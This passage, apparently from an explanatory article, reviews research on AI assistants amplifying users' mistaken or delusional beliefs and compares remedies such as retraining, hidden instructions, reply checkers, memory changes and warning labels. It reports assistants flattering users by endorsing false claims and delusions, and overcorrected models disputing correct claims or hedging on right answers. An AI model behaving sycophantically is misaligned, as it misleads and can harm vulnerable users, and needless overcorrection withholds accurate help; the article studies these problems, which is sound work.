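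Amplification has the most support. In Anthropic's data, assistants validated users' existing beliefs far more often than they invented new ones, and the chat logs are consistent with users and assistants influencing each other. The assistants in those logs endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs, though part of that gap may be because assistants write longer messages. Creation remains plausible in individual cases such as Brooks's, where the most alarming claims came from ChatGPT. Attraction must account for an unknown number of the reported cases, given how many people use chatbots and how many become psychotic every year.

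## What reduces the effect, and at what cost?

If assistants mostly strengthen beliefs that users already hold, an obvious remedy is to make the assistants agree less. Researchers and developers have tried changing assistants' training, the instructions and memories they receive, how users phrase their messages and the warnings users see. Nearly all the tests measured the assistants' replies, so we know much less about whether any remedy makes users less certain of false beliefs.

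### Why less agreement is a poor target

Suppose 100 users each make a claim to an assistant, and 60 of the claims are right. The assistant agrees with 90% of the right claims and 90% of the wrong ones. One developer trains it to disagree more with everyone, while another trains it to disagree only when it has good evidence that the user is wrong.

| Assistant | Agrees with correct claims (of 60) | Agrees with mistaken claims (of 40) | Total agreement | Share of endorsed claims that are correct |
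|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 36 | 90 | 60% |
| Disagrees more with everybody | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60% |
| Disagrees when the evidence does | 54 | 8 | 62 | 87% |

The second assistant disputes 30 correct claims, and users still cannot tell from its agreement whether they are right. The third assistant agrees more often overall but supports far fewer mistakes. A test that only counts agreement would nevertheless rank the second assistant best.

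### Training

Some real training methods have the second assistant's problem. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models in two situations. In one, the model had answered correctly and a simulated user suggested a wrong answer without giving evidence. In the other, the model had answered wrongly and received a note with relevant evidence. A good model should keep its answer in the first situation and change it in the second.

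The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. Three of the four gave in less often on all four sets of questions, but in 9 of those 12 combinations of model and question set, the model also became worse at using evidence on at least one of two measures. Some losses were only a point or two, but others were severe. On a fact-checking task, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 33 percentage points less often but also corrected its own mistakes about 50 points less often. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, rarely gave in before the training and did so more often afterwards.

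Training for both goals at once worked better, but still failed to improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and question set. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other. The two might be easier to separate in larger models, but the study did not include any.

Other training methods are meant to be more selective. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) describes an early method that trained models on generated examples where the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. It worked best when the researchers first removed claims the model couldn't identify as true or false, presumably because this training can't teach a model to rely on knowledge it doesn't have. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the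 training reward into five parts, including rewards for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the information supplied and being correct. This reduced one form of sycophancy by up to 17 points, although the training had not included that kind of pressure.

Inoculation prompting has been less successful. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model learns to produce it only when asked. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on mathematical questions the method rarely led models to correct a user's false claim. A model that stops endorsing a wrong answer may not supply the right one, which users need to correct their belief.

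### What developers say they have achieved

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that while training GPT-5, it had scored replies for sycophancy and rewarded less sycophantic ones. On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements of real use, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

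Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on tests of sycophancy and of encouraging delusions. In a harder test, the models had to continue real conversations that had already gone wrong. Haiku 4.5 changed course in 37% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Opus 4.5 in 10%. Anthropic explained that it had trained Haiku to push back more, and that users could find this excessive. Google announced in November 2025 that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic but gave no figure in the announcement.

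Independent tests support some of these statements. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each and found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less in the ordinary chat interface. It also found large differences between the chat interface and the programming interface that researchers normally use for automated tests, so a remedy that works in such tests may work differently in the product people use.

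404 Media describes a comparison of five models in conversations with a user who showed signs of delusion. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest, and the safer models became more cautious as the conversations went on. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, although Google had claimed that Gemini was less sycophantic. All these models now have newer versions, and none of the figures measure how confident users were in their beliefs.

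### Instructions and automatic checks

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a hidden instruction to every conversation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives two examples. The milder instruction is to consider whether a claim is correct before agreeing. The firmer one is to treat users' claims as "hypotheses to evaluate", and not to change an answer merely because the user objects.

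Such instructions help, but they can also make a model express uncertainty about questions it had answered correctly. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested models on questions accompanied by a user's mistaken belief. An instruction against sycophancy reduced switches from a correct answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without step-by-step reasoning, the instruction also turned about a fifth of the answers they had got right despite the user's belief into expressions of uncertainty, so the user would no longer be corrected.

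Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first instruction is one of the few remedies tested on both models and people. It clearly improved the model's answers, but its effect on people's certainty about policy opinions was much less clear.

A developer can also have a second program check each reply. *The Silicon Mirror* (Shah, 2026) describes a system in which this program rejects sycophantic drafts and has the model rewrite them. On 437 questions based on common misconceptions, the system reduced sycophancy from 9.6% to 1.4% in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 46.0% to 14.2% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) similarly intervenes only when a detector finds a problem, because correcting every answer can spoil those that were already right.

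### Changing what an assistant remembers

A stored profile can contain a user's mistake without the assistant's correction. Bensal and colleagues tried three ways of fixing this in Mem0, the most harmful memory system in their tests. The first added a caveat that memories may be opinions or misconceptions. The second extracted notes from the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages. The third replaced the notes with a prose summary that included both sides of the conversation.

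| Memory | Switched to the user's wrong answer, moral questions | Same, science and medicine | Accuracy in recalling past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mem0 | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| With a caveat | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Notes from both sides | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summary reduced switching by more than two thirds without making the assistant more forgetful. Neither of the better fixes is ready for use. The second fix often combined the user's mistake and the assistant's correction into a single, contradictory opinion and attributed it to the user. The summaries could not reconcile old information with new, so contradictions would accumulate over months.

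Bensal and colleagues did not report whether the fixes also weakened the benefit of storing correct beliefs. Adding a caveat that the model should distrust its memories could easily do that. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a paper from Meta, suggests withholding a user's profile when a question calls for factual correction, but does not test this. Both studies measured only the models' replies, not users' confidence in their beliefs.

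### Asking instead of telling

Users can get less agreement by not revealing what they think. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) turned 40 questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, into statements of varying certainty. They scored replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Replies to the questions scored close to zero, and replies to the statements scored about 3.6 points higher (24% of the scale). "I am convinced" drew more sycophancy than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement.

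The researchers also had models rewrite statements as questions before answering them. When one model rewrote the message and another answered it, the estimated reduction in sycophancy was about 2.7 times that from telling the model not to be sycophantic. This makes sense because the answering model received a question with no stated view to agree with. But none of the 40 questions had a clear answer, so the study doesn't show how often rewording prevents a model from endorsing a falsehood.

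*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on factual questions. An opinion influenced their answers most when presented as shared with the model ("we think") and least when attributed to another AI. A user who wants a frank assessment of a theory could therefore present it as another chatbot's suggestion.

In research on web searches and chatbots, Eugina Leung and Oleg Urminsky (2025) found that people's beliefs changed more when a search tool returned broad results than when it returned results matching a slanted query. Encouraging people to correct for their own slanted searches had limited success. This suggests that developers may achieve more by automatically rewriting users' messages as neutral questions than by advising users to do so.

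### Asking for the opposing case

Thinking of reasons against a belief can reduce overconfidence. In a second experiment in *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat and colleagues had people write down a reason for or against their answer before rating their confidence. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, probably because people had already thought of supporting reasons without being asked.

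Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar technique on strong opinions in 1984. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies with opposite conclusions. Those told to be as objective as possible still became more extreme. Participants did not become more extreme when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. The specific procedure worked better than the general appeal, much as rewriting a statement as a question works better than telling a model not to be sycophantic.

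A user could partly reduce the effect by asking an assistant for the best case against their belief. Experiments with chatbots that challenge users suggest that this would make people less certain on average, but researchers assigned those chatbots, and the users did not ask to be challenged. People who ask for opposing arguments may take them more seriously, or may dismiss them as something they told the assistant to write.

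Asking a model to argue against your belief can also make you doubt something true, because a model can write a persuasive case against a true belief, as it can for a false conspiracy theory. Asking for the strongest evidence on both sides, without saying which side you favour, carries less of that risk.

### Warning users

Warning labels are the easiest remedy to require by law, and legislators in California and New York have considered disclosure rules for companion chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested three labels on 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with an affirming assistant for eight turns. The first label said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also warned of harm to relationships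 and well-being. A control group saw no label.

The basic label had no detectable effect. The table shows, in standard deviations (SD), how the other two labels changed people's ratings compared with no label.

| Rating | Sycophancy warning | Warning that also mentioned harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the assistant's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Objectivity of the assistant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
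| Being in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues' data leave open whether warnings reduce an assistant's influence, although the researchers conclude that warnings change only what people think of it. Before the experiment, they chose 0.15 SD as the smallest effect of interest, but the confidence intervals for ratings of being in the right include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20 SD. The estimated drops in those ratings are also nearly as large as the drop in perceived objectivity, which was significant.

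Even a reduction of 0.20 SD would be small compared with the gap of about 0.6 SD between affirming and disapproving assistants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. Everyone in the warning experiment talked to an affirming assistant, so the experiment can't measure how much of the assistant's effect the labels removed.

Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warnings also failed to reduce overconfidence after political discussions with a sycophantic AI. A short lesson about AI may even backfire. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that one did not significantly reduce students' reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect suggestions but made them ignore more of its correct ones. Like an overcorrected model, the students became more resistant without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

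A label on every conversation has a similar weakness, because users can't tell from it which replies to doubt. The simulated users who learned about sycophancy could at least estimate from the replies how sycophantic their assistant was. A warning on a particular reply, such as a note that the evidence came from one side, might be more useful, but these experiments did not test one.

### Dislike, and the value of support

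An assistant that corrects people may lose users, which gives companies a reason not to offer one. People rated the accuracy-first assistant lower for trust and respect. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not want more sycophancy than the default assistant provided, so a company might lose few users by refusing to add more.

Affirmation can also help people in distress. Noshin and colleagues recommend that designers weigh the emotional needs of vulnerable users instead of removing sycophancy altogether. Someone who says "Nobody at work spoke to me today, so they must all be plotting against me" expresses a feeling and makes a factual claim. An assistant can reply that the day sounds lonely without agreeing that there is a plot. Refusing all sympathy would withdraw support without correcting the belief.

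It is harder to train a model to be both sympathetic and accurate than to write a single reply that is both. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate and more likely to validate false beliefs, particularly when users said they were sad.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that assistants could ask questions about a user's problem before taking a side. An assistant might ask the person who suspects a plot what else could explain the silence, which gives them attention while prompting them to consider the opposite. Researchers still need to test whether this makes people less certain of false beliefs while they keep the true ones.
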